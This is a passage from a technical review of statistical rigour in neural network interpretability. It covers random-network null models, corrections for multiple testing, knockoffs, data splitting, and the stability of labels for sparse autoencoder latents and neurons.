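The noise control helps explain the result. Each occurrence of a word normally enters the network as the same vector, and random layers keep different words distinguishable. In a simple version of the argument, from Heap and colleagues, the input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which combines the same sparse features z along new directions. The autoencoder may be describing the random network accurately, because the structure it finds came from the text.

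In Heap and colleagues' examples, latents from the randomised networks responded to single words or fragments, such as "small", "papers" or "Fest". The researchers also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens but still fitted their descriptions well. In random networks, latents with a wider spread tended to fit their descriptions worse. The average interpretability score did not show this difference.

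Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be sparse in the input the way words are.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. It uses the same p-value formula as the permutation test, but each null score comes from running the whole analysis on a network with random weights. The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

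| Task | Result against guessing | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer did much better | No layer did significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Higher accuracy, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers did significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia-160M | The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance | The final layers did significantly better |

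The test measures only what the trained layers add to information already available in the words, so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. The probe used the average of all the token vectors in a sentence, and even in a random network that average probably reflects whether the sentence contains words like "awful". A non-significant result also doesn't prove that trained and random networks are equal, and the trained model's advantage did grow in later layers. The paper similarly warns against concluding that the other BERT layers lack information about parts of speech.

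For the map coordinates, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers. Passing the vectors through random layers reduced the explained variance to about 38%. The trained layers improved on that baseline, but much of the "map" was already present in the word vectors. The choice of weights to randomise therefore determines what the test can show, and the paper recommends that researchers report that choice.

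To test latent A this way, a researcher could train an autoencoder of the same size on a randomised copy of the model and find the latent that best matches contract language. If that latent had an IoU of 0.50, perhaps because words like "hereinafter" appear mostly in contracts, vocabulary would explain most of A's 0.57. If it had an IoU of 0.05, the model's training would be a much better explanation of A's score.

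### Scores that do separate trained from untrained

Some measures pass these checks. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders for image models with an untrained one and with random activations. Their matching score, the F1 between human labels and the best one to three latents for each attribute, was clearly lower in both random conditions. Their perturbation score, which measures whether those latents switch on or off when a generated image gains or loses the attribute, fell almost to zero in both. But one of the three existing measures they tested was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

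These results conflict less with Korznikov and colleagues' than they seem to. Klotz and colleagues' untrained autoencoder was entirely random, which makes it easier to beat than one with a trained encoder. Their dictionaries were also much smaller, at 128 to 4,096 latents. They found that larger untrained dictionaries get better matching scores, because they have more latents that could match by chance, so they subtract the untrained score at each size. Even after this correction, the matching score for TopK autoencoders on bird images rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply.

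Noise in the benchmarks may also explain some of the close results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated common tests on one fixed autoencoder with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one latent, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and its best rival on that test was 0.029. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect differences of 0.004, so it would be much better for checking whether the gap is real.

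Chanin also found that two other benchmark scores can fall as an autoencoder trains, which would make a barely trained version look better than the finished one. Scoring an untrained autoencoder is an easy way to detect this kind of failure before relying on a new measure.

### Concepts that occur together

A component can score above all of these nulls and still have the wrong label. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 contract passages contain numbered clauses, as do 450 other passages, and that A responds only to the clauses. It is active on 800 of the 900 and 400 of the 450, or 89% of each group. These are the same counts that gave A its IoU of 0.57 for contract language, but its IoU for numbered clauses would be 0.89.

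The remedy is to shuffle the contract labels separately within two groups, passages with numbered clauses and passages without. Two-thirds of the passages with clauses are contracts, so the shuffled labels would give A's 1,200 active passages an average of 800 hits by chance, up from 12. This removes the evidence that A represents contract language.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a restricted shuffle of this kind. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched, meaning copied into another run. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes from the main analysis still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama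 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' success, though another confounder could.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this kind of ambiguity as one of four ways in which an interpretability claim can fail. Here they are with invented examples for latent A:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The researcher estimates A's precision from 20 passages, or picks A from thousands of latents without correcting for the search |
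| Misspecification | "Contract language" is the best label on the list, but no label on the list fits A well |
| Non-identifiability | "Contract language" and "numbered clauses" fit A's activity equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures when A is active and announces that the model uses A to recognise contracts |

Ordinary statistical methods address estimation error, and nulls such as random networks help with mismatched claims. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. If contracts and numbered clauses always occurred together, the restricted shuffle would leave every label unchanged. The researcher would need passages with one but not the other to tell the two apart.

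## Controlling false discoveries across a search

Most reported matches between latents and concepts come from a search. A researcher looking for a latent that represents contract language scores every latent in the dictionary and reports the best ones, which produces matches even when no latent represents the concept. If 16,384 latents have no connection to contract language, about 819 will still pass a test at p < 0.05, because each has a 5% chance of passing.

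### How searching inflates scores

Searching for the best concept for a given latent has the same problem. Suppose a latent is active on 1,200 of the 100,000 passages, like A, but is unrelated to all 500 concepts on a list, each with a base rate of 1%. A typical concept will have about 12 hits by chance, but the best of the 500 will have about 23. That concept would have a p-value of about 0.003 if tested alone, so a researcher who ignored the other 499 would give the latent a false label.

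The inflation is worse in small datasets. With 100 passages that contain the concept and 100 that don't, the best of 16,384 unrelated components would have an AUROC of about 0.66. On new passages, its expected AUROC would be 0.50.

When a researcher picks the highest-scoring latent from a search, its estimated precision is usually too high, even if the latent is related to the concept. Suppose ten latents each have a true precision of 0.5, and the researcher estimates each one's precision from 20 passages. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.67 on average. Reporting 0.67 as that latent's precision would be misleading.

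*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known demonstration of false matches. The researchers put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. Without correction for the number of tests, 16 voxels were significant at p < 0.001, and some formed a cluster in the brain cavity. Chance would produce about eight in that many independent tests. No voxels remained significant after either of two standard corrections, even at a relaxed error rate of 25%.

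The salmon study targeted the common practice of reporting uncorrected results. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues report that 26% of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* and 33 of 42 posters at one conference session used no correction. People often cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the study's only figure, which shows just the uncorrected result. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues scanned another dead fish and again found clusters that disappeared after correction.

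*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a similar demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT. The researchers averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with sentiment. Some correlations passed p < 0.05, though the researchers expect none to survive correction. A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't remove that result, so it should be compared with the random-network null from the previous section.

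### Corrections for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match among 16,384 latents at or below 5%, the p-value cut-off is 0.05 ÷ 16,384, or about 3 in a million. This works no matter how the latents depend on one another.

Permutation tests take a lot of computation at such a small cut-off, because each latent needs about 328,000 shuffles before it can pass. The minimum-effect test is still necessary, because a latent active on 1,200 passages can meet the cut-off with only 31 contract hits.

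The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of announced matches that are false. The researcher chooses a target FDR, q, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the p-value at rank i is i × q ÷ m. The researcher finds the last rank whose p-value is within its limit, then accepts as matches that latent and every latent ranked before it, which means rejecting the null hypothesis for each.

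Here are some ranks from an invented search with q = 0.1 and m = 16,384:

| Rank | p-value (per million) | Limit (per million) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 6 | Yes |
| 35 | 90 | 214 | Yes |
| 36 | 225 | 220 | No |
| 40 | 238 | 244 | Yes |
| 41 | 310 | 250 | No |

If number 40 is the last p-value within its limit, the researcher accepts the first 40 latents, including number 36, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. The p-value cut-off is then about 0.00024, which is 80 times Bonferroni's. About four of 16,384 unrelated latents would pass that cut-off by chance, which is 10% of the 40 accepted.

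The 10% is an average over repeated searches, so more than four of these 40 could be false. It also applies only to the complete list. If the researcher shows just the five most surprising matches, the FDR for those five could be much higher.

Benjamini–Hochberg guarantees this rate when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Latents may not meet either condition, because Top-K autoencoders and feature absorption can both make one latent inactive when others are active. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version keeps the guarantee under any dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 tests, so the cut-off for 40 matches falls to about 24 in a million. At q = 0.1, it is stricter than a 5% Bonferroni correction unless it accepts at least six latents.

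Another option is to limit the chance of making k or more false matches. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) does this with autoencoder latents used to measure concepts in economic survey responses. One design tests whether each of about 10,000 latents is active more often in the responses of people who received some information than in those of people who didn't. The method resamples the data to estimate how the tests depend on one another, which makes it less conservative than corrections designed for the worst case. Carlson's claims are about the survey responses, so they don't require the language model to use the latents.

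The local false discovery rate estimates how likely an individual match is to be false. If z is the test score, f₀ its density among unrelated latents, f its density among all latents and π₀ the share of latents that are unrelated, then

local FDR = π₀ × f₀(z) ÷ f(z)

In the invented search, 35 latents have p-values below 100 per million, a range where about 1.6 would be expected by chance. The other five have p-values between 100 and 244 per million, where about 2.4 would be expected by chance. The local FDR therefore averages about 5% for the stronger group and nearly 50% for the weaker one, although the whole list has an FDR of 10%. The estimate for the weaker group is very rough because that group has only five latents.

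Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, used local FDR to search for concept directions. They wanted to extend TCAV, which measures how often moving an input's activations in a given direction raises the probability of a class. They considered Benjamini–Hochberg first, but it would have required a separate randomisation test for each direction. Some directions also raised the probability for every input, giving them the maximum score and a p-value of zero.

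They therefore scored each direction by how much its effect varied between inputs, and estimated the null distribution f₀ from the bulk of the scores. They tried this on 500 random directions in a small network that classified points in a square. The flagged directions mostly matched the boundaries between the classes. This result is encouraging, but the method assumes that most directions are uninteresting. If most of them mattered, the estimated null would include real effects and the method would flag only the most extreme directions.

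The right correction depends on what the researcher wants to announce:

| Method | What it limits | Cut-off for 16,384 latents | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false match (5%) | 3 per million | One high-stakes claim |
| Limit on k or more errors | Chance of at least k false matches | Depends on k and the dependence | A list in which a few errors are tolerable |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false matches (10%) | 244 per million if it accepts 40 | A catalogue of latents for further study |
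| Benjamini–Yekutieli | The same share, under any dependence | 24 per million if it accepts 40 | A catalogue of latents with strong or unknown dependence |
| Local FDR | Chance that a particular match is false | Depends on the distribution of scores | Deciding which entries in a catalogue to trust |

### Which tests belong together

All of these corrections depend on the family, the set of tests over which the researcher controls errors. It should include every test that could have produced the reported finding. If a researcher tries four layers and three activation thresholds before finding a contract latent, and each layer has 16,384 latents, the family has 196,608 tests. The Bonferroni cut-off is then about 0.25 in a million. If the researcher named one latent, threshold and score before seeing the data, the family has one test and needs no correction.

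Pooling matches across concepts can hide the fact that all of one concept's matches are false. Suppose a search over 500 concepts produces 20,000 matches at q = 0.1, an average of 40 per concept. The p-value cut-off is again 0.00024, so a concept with no genuine matches will still get about four false ones, even though the pooled FDR may be correct at 10%. Anyone making claims about individual concepts should control the FDR within each one, and should also account for the number of concepts searched if only some will be reported.

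Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, looked for latents associated with the probability that a language model gives to the right answer. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.05 separately within each task, such as naming a country's capital. Before testing, they filtered the latents by how often each was active, leaving between 329 and 679 per model.

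This kind of filter is valid because it doesn't use the labels. In the contract dataset, a latent active on only two passages has a p-value of at least 0.0001 even if both are contracts, so it cannot pass Bonferroni. Dropping such latents before testing makes the cut-off for the others less strict. Dropping latents because they correlate poorly with the labels would be invalid, since those tests were part of the search.

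### Selecting on one half and confirming on the other

A correction reduces the number of false matches, but the scores of the matches that pass are still inflated. The researcher needs new data to remove that inflation. Bennett and colleagues make the same distinction for brain imaging, where a region chosen for its high correlation will have an inflated correlation in the data used to choose it.

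The usual solution is to split the probing dataset. The researcher searches all 16,384 latents on one half, picks, say, the best 20, and tests only those on the other half. The Bonferroni cut-off is then 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0025. A latent active on 600 passages in the second half would need about 15 contract hits, which is nearly the same precision as 31 hits among 1,200 passages. Splitting therefore makes the final test only slightly harder to pass in this case, although a weak match may miss the top 20 on the first half.

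The halves should contain different documents, and the researcher should fix the activation threshold, score and label before looking at the second half. If the researcher chooses a different latent after a failed confirmation, the second half becomes part of the search. Guo and colleagues selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others, after removing ten evaluation prompts that also appeared in the selection data.

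*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents on one set of physics data and re-evaluates them on another. It also compares each candidate with latents that are active about as often. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses separate text for training the autoencoder, selecting latents and testing them. It takes the 150 highest-ranked latents from each autoencoder but doesn't count their passing the selection threshold as a finding, because the selection guaranteed it. Splitting the data can leave too few examples to test the selected latents. In one of the paper's earlier rankings, the twelve latents rated most selective had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text.

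Confirmation on new passages also can't detect a mistake that both halves of the data share, such as labelling a latent "contract language" when it responds to numbered clauses. A confirmed association doesn't show that the model relies on the latent, either. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, removing the highest-ranked latent for a language question barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked one raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They acknowledge that they chose this example after seeing their overall results.

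### How knockoffs work

The corrections above usually apply to tests of one latent at a time, so they can accept many latents that carry the same information. Suppose one latent responds to words such as "awful" and another responds to horror films, which happen to get bad reviews in the dataset. Both correlate with negative sentiment, even if the horror latent adds no information beyond the "awful" latent. Knockoffs test whether each latent adds information about the label beyond the other latents in the analysis.

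The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each latent without using the labels. The copies have to be realistic enough that swapping any latents with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged. The researcher then trains one model to predict the label from the latents and copies together. For latent j, the knockoff statistic is

W_j = |weight on the latent| − |weight on its copy|

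If latent j adds no information, its W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative statistics therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects every latent with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

At q = 0.1, the 1 in the numerator means the method must select either at least ten latents or none. The method is therefore useful for building a catalogue but can't support a claim about a single latent.

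Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, applied knockoffs to image classifiers that first predict concepts, then use them to predict a class. They learned the concepts on one part of the data and selected the important ones on another. With standard ways of learning concepts, knockoffs selected more than 80% of them, because nearly every learned concept had some relation to the class. This is again the problem of significant but tiny effects, which controlling the FDR doesn't solve. Xu and colleagues responded by training the classifier to rely on fewer concepts.

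### The 129 sentiment latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made a knockoff of each and selected 129 latents at q = 0.1. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents encode information about sentiment and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

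The method is sensible for this problem, but the evidence for both conclusions is weak. The most serious technical issue is that Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the latents. Xu and colleagues explain that matching these is enough when the data are normal, but that the FDR guarantee otherwise fails. Sparse latents are far from normal. One of the highest-ranked latents in the study is active on only 5% of sentences and exactly zero on the rest, while its knockoff is almost never exactly zero. The true FDR could therefore be above or below 10%.

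Even with perfect knockoffs, 10% would be the expected share of false selections over many repetitions. Enkhbayar instead suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of these 129 latents are false selections. The knockoffs are also random, and the study used one seed. Another seed could select a noticeably different set of latents, so it would be better to repeat the procedure many times and report how often it selects each one.

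Keeping only the most active latents doesn't invalidate the test, because this step doesn't use the sentiment labels. But it leaves out more than 98% of the dictionary, including any rare latents that respond to specific kinds of praise or criticism. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this may miss important latents. A latent may also be selected only because it correlates with one that was left out, since the test measures only what each latent adds to the other 511.

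There is little reason to call the 383 unselected latents noise. If two latents carry the same information, neither adds much to the other, and the method may select only one or neither. Strong correlations also make this type of knockoff closely resemble the original latents, so real signals are harder to detect. The paper's results suggest that the method missed some of these signals. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. If the knockoffs are valid, uninformative latents should have positive and negative statistics about equally often, so the surplus of 152 positive statistics suggests that at least roughly 150 latents carry some signal, more than the 129 selected. Taylor and colleagues argue that treating results below a threshold as zero in brain images confuses weak evidence with evidence of no effect.

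Enkhbayar also describes latents with strongly negative statistics as actively misleading, but these statistics don't identify a special type of latent. A negative statistic means that the classifier gave more weight to the knockoff than to the latent, and the lowest was −0.445. The method depends on uninformative latents having negative statistics about half the time, and some of these will be strongly negative by chance. At the selected threshold of 0.158, the formula allows up to 11 statistics of −0.158 or lower and uses their number to estimate how many of the 129 are false matches.

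The paper supports its selection with two measures of separation. The average statistic of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of the others, and Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means in standard deviations, is 1.79. Both comparisons are circular because the paper used the same statistic to separate the two groups. Sorting 512 random numbers from a normal distribution and splitting them at the same point would give a ratio of about 2 and a Cohen's d of about 2.7. The ratio of 5.4 suggests a long tail of high statistics, but the reported d is lower than the value for random numbers.

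The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also hard to interpret because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences. According to the main text, the classifier used the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. An unpenalised linear classifier with 1,024 random inputs would correctly fit about 72% of 4,096 random labels. The study's classifier penalised large weights, which would lower that baseline, but 50% is still the wrong baseline. A figure caption instead attributes the 77.4% to the 129 selected latents alone, for which the baseline would be about 57%. Accuracy on new sentences would show whether the classifier does better than chance.

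An association with sentiment labels doesn't show that a latent represents sentiment. The highest-ranked latent is active on 74% of the sentences, and Enkhbayar suggests it encodes a broadly relevant sentiment pattern. But it could also respond to sentence length, a film genre or a style of writing that is more common in positive reviews. Enkhbayar notes that the method doesn't explain what the latents represent or establish that they have a causal role, but still calls the selected latents genuine computational features.

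Diffusion models may produce better knockoffs because they can learn more complex dependence than means and covariances capture. In the simulations in *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025), knockoffs generated this way found more of the real signals than knockoffs made with autoencoders, while keeping the FDR at its target. Ge and Lu applied the method to gene activity in mouse cells, so it still needs testing on sparse latents. A researcher could test the method by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from 50 known latents, and counting how many of the selected latents are not among those 50.

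## Sample size and the stability of a label

Latent A's IoU of 0.57 would be much less reliable if it came from 1,000 passages instead of 100,000. At the same rates, it would rest on about 8 hits among 14 passages, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.82. With so few passages, a component whose true IoU is 0.45 would reach a cut-off of 0.5 about 45% of the time. The lower confidence limit, not just the score, should therefore exceed the cut-off.

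*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applied this rule when it measured how often 7,561 defensible versions of one analysis disagreed about which parts of a model were responsible for its behaviour. The lower limit of the interval for the disagreement rate had to exceed 0.20, a threshold fixed in advance. Pairs of versions disagreed 73% of the time (interval 72% to 74%), and of the two most common claims, one identified early layers and the other late layers. A confidence interval from any single version would not have shown this disagreement, because it accounts for sampling variation but not for the researcher's choices.

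### How many inputs a score rests on

When a score is a share of m independent inputs, its approximate 95% limits are

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ m)

For IoU, m is the number of inputs with the concept, activity or both. For A, m is 1,400, which gives limits of 0.545 and 0.597. The other 98,600 passages don't narrow the interval, so a large dataset can still leave the score for a rare concept very uncertain. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that reliable intervals can require from a few dozen to several thousand cases, and that the choice of score strongly affects how the intervals behave.

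If A's 1,400 passages were 140 groups of ten near-copies, the correct interval would be about three times as wide. Resampling whole documents, as in the minimum-effect tests, accounts for this.

### Labelling as learning in reverse

These limits suit a match that the researcher chose in advance. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives limits for a label selected by searching over concepts. It treats labelling a neuron as roughly machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches fixed human labels, while labelling searches for a concept that matches a fixed neuron. In both cases, the selected candidate may score well partly because of quirks in the data, so the mathematics that bounds overfitting in learning also applies to labels.

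Suppose that, for any δ, the error in one concept's measured score is less than r(δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. With N candidate concepts, the Bonferroni correction again implies that all the measured scores are within r(δ/N) of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. When they are, the true score of the winner, the candidate with the highest measured score, is at most 2r(δ/N) below that of the best candidate, because the winner's measured score may be too high by r(δ/N) and the best candidate's too low by the same amount.

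For most of the scores, the margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its expected value:

r(δ) = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m)

AUC has a margin of the same form from a separate result. The scores differ in m, the effective sample size. These are the 95% margins for latent A:

| Score | What m counts | m for A | Margin, one concept | Margin, 500 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
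| Accuracy | All inputs | 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| IoU | Inputs with the concept or activity | 1,400 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| Precision | Active inputs | 1,200 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Hit rate | Inputs with the concept | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.070 |
| AUC | All inputs × share with the concept × share without | 990 | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The paper's table defines these quantities as shares of the dataset, but the formula requires counts, which the appendix uses. With shares, A's margin would be about 19, even though the score runs from 0 to 1.

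With 500 candidate concepts, the lower limit on A's IoU is about 0.51, just above a cut-off of 0.5. But if the researcher also picked A out of 16,384 latents, the search covered 8.2 million pairs. The margin then grows to about 0.08 and the lower limit falls to 0.49, so A fails. A could still pass if the researcher picked the pair on one half of the data and tested it on the other. If its IoU were still 0.57 on the second half, the margin for a single pair on 700 inputs would be 0.05 and the lower limit 0.52.

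Accuracy has by far the smallest margin, at 0.007, but this is still larger than the difference between A's accuracy and the accuracy of a latent that never activates.

### A common and a rare concept

Yan and colleagues checked how fast the scores converge by simulating a neuron active on 5% of inputs and two concepts, one present in 5% of inputs and the other in 0.1%. They drew 1,000 artificial datasets at each sample size and recorded the error that 95% of them stayed below. Accuracy converged fastest for both concepts. For the common concept, AUC came next, and IoU, precision and hit rate were similar. For the rare one, AUC and hit rate were much worse than IoU and precision. They suggest switching to another score when AUC converges slowly on a rare concept.

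This advice needs some care because scores close to zero have small errors simply because they have little room to vary. The simulated neuron was active on 90% of the inputs with the rare concept, but it was active on 50 times as many inputs as had the concept, so its true IoU and precision were both only about 0.018. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error of the IoU would be about 0.006, a third of its value, while the standard error of the hit rate would be about 0.09, a tenth of its value. The IoU was based on about 500 inputs only because the neuron was so often active on inputs without the concept, whereas the IoU of a perfect detector of the same concept would be based on ten.

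In a second simulation, with 1,000 candidate concepts, the gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as much data.

### Reporting a set of concepts

Several candidates often have nearly the same score, so a single label can hide how close the contest was. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report a confidence set of explanations for this reason. Yan and colleagues offer a simple way to build one, which they call Bootstrap Explanation:

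1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing dataset, with replacement.
2. Run the usual labelling method on it and record the winning concept.
3. Repeat until there are 100 winners.
4. Add concepts to the set, starting with the most frequent winner, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If latent A were labelled "contract language" in 70 runs, "numbered clauses" in 22 and "legal notices" in 5, the set would contain all three labels. The procedure works with any labelling method. It can take little compute, because the network has to process each input only once. In one test, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

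Yan and colleagues applied it to two tools for image networks, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more concrete labels and was more stable. CLIP-Dissect gave more abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it sometimes found a concept that the other tool missed. They also compared the tools on two other networks:

| Network | Average share of runs won by the top concept (Network Dissection / CLIP-Dissect) | Average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs (Network Dissection / CLIP-Dissect) |
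|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% / 67% | 2.1 / 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% / 51% | 1.3 / 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% / 54% | 7.0 / 5.6 |

They suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the concept's location in the image. The ConvNeXt result doesn't fit that explanation well. Stability may also depend on the list of concepts, since near-synonyms such as "contract" and "agreement" would split the wins between them.

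### What the guarantee is worth

Yan and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that the set contains the right concept. The formula assumes that the right concept is among the candidates, which is often in doubt. Their motivating example is a neuron in a chest X-ray model that is thought to represent lung opacity but actually responds to hospital-specific markings. Resampling would not reveal this error if "hospital markings" were missing from the list of candidates.

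The formula also assumes that the right concept's true score exceeds every other concept's by some margin Δ. This margin determines p, an upper bound on the chance that one run picks the wrong concept. For A, with 500 candidates, p is about 0.9 if Δ is 0.10 IoU and about 0.04 if Δ is 0.12. So the guarantee is informative only when the margin is large, and then a single run on the original data already picks the right concept at least 96% of the time.

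The formula differs between the main text and the appendix. When the set accounts for exactly 95 of 100 runs, the main text gives the probability of at most four wrong runs. The end of the appendix proof swaps p and 1 − p, which gives the probability of at most four right runs. For p = 0.01, the first is 0.997 and the second is practically zero. The argument instead implies a guarantee equal to the probability of at least six right runs, because the set omits the right concept only if that concept won five runs or fewer. The main-text probability is lower than this, so it is safe but too cautious.

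But the most serious problem is that all three versions treat the 100 runs as independent, when every resample comes from the same dataset and shares its sampling error. With independent runs, the set would almost certainly contain the right concept even if each run were right only half the time. But if a wrong concept happens to lead in that one dataset by two standard errors, it will come first in about 98% of the resamples, and the set will usually contain nothing else.

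The procedure still usefully describes how close the candidates were. With only two candidates, it would omit the better one in fewer than about 5% of datasets, much like an ordinary significance test. With 500, many more candidates could take the lead by luck, so the 95 in the procedure is best read as a share of runs.

### Scores that change with the draw

The scores that language models give to descriptions of latents are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly with different random draws of example texts. They measured the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, where 1 is perfect and below 0.5 counts as poor. That share was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other for the score based on recognising which texts activate a latent, and about zero in both for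 the score based on predicting activations token by token. The average over all latents was much steadier, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

For most of the scores, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check that requires, among other things, an overlap of at least twice the chance level. In a pool of 250 latents, two top-ten lists share 0.4 latents on average by chance, so a single shared latent is enough to meet this lenient threshold.

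### What more data of the same kind can't fix

A larger sample reduces only the errors that come from random sampling. If the probing dataset differs from the text that the claim is about, more of the same data makes the researcher more confident in a label that may not hold for that text.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of several neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Any one of these datasets would have supported a confident label, and resampling the Quora questions would probably have confirmed the song label.

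Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of random sets, but the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and nearby sentences tend to be similar, so the extreme end of any direction will usually hold a group of related sentences.

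In each of the study's four datasets, for 23–30% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce, and the study doesn't conclude that every label is an illusion. It is strong evidence against labels based on the top sentences from one source, and weaker evidence about labels tested over the full range of activations.

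*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found similar failures with sparse autoencoders. It tested published labels for latents in Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Latents whose labels described a topic or meaning were inactive on the Serbian version of a sentence up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They also missed up to 1.35 times as many sentences in Serbian Cyrillic as in Serbian Latin script, although only the letters differ. Karne treats the fourfold figure as an upper bound because the test used only latents that were already active on the English original. This selection favored neither Serbian script, so the comparison between them is cleaner. The analysis also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so it would count a latent that was active only earlier as a miss.

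The choice of dataset can also lead a researcher to the wrong latent. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched for latents that indicate whether a model can answer a question. The best ones reached about 80% accuracy on the dataset used to find them but transferred inconsistently to others. There were good latents for some of the other datasets, but the search had not picked them. Linear probes were also unreliable on new data, so the problem isn't limited to autoencoders.

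*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It took labels based on chat data and measured their F1 on other kinds of text. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the distribution of F1 was similar across three quite different datasets. These results are preliminary, and a similar distribution doesn't mean that the same latents scored well on each dataset.

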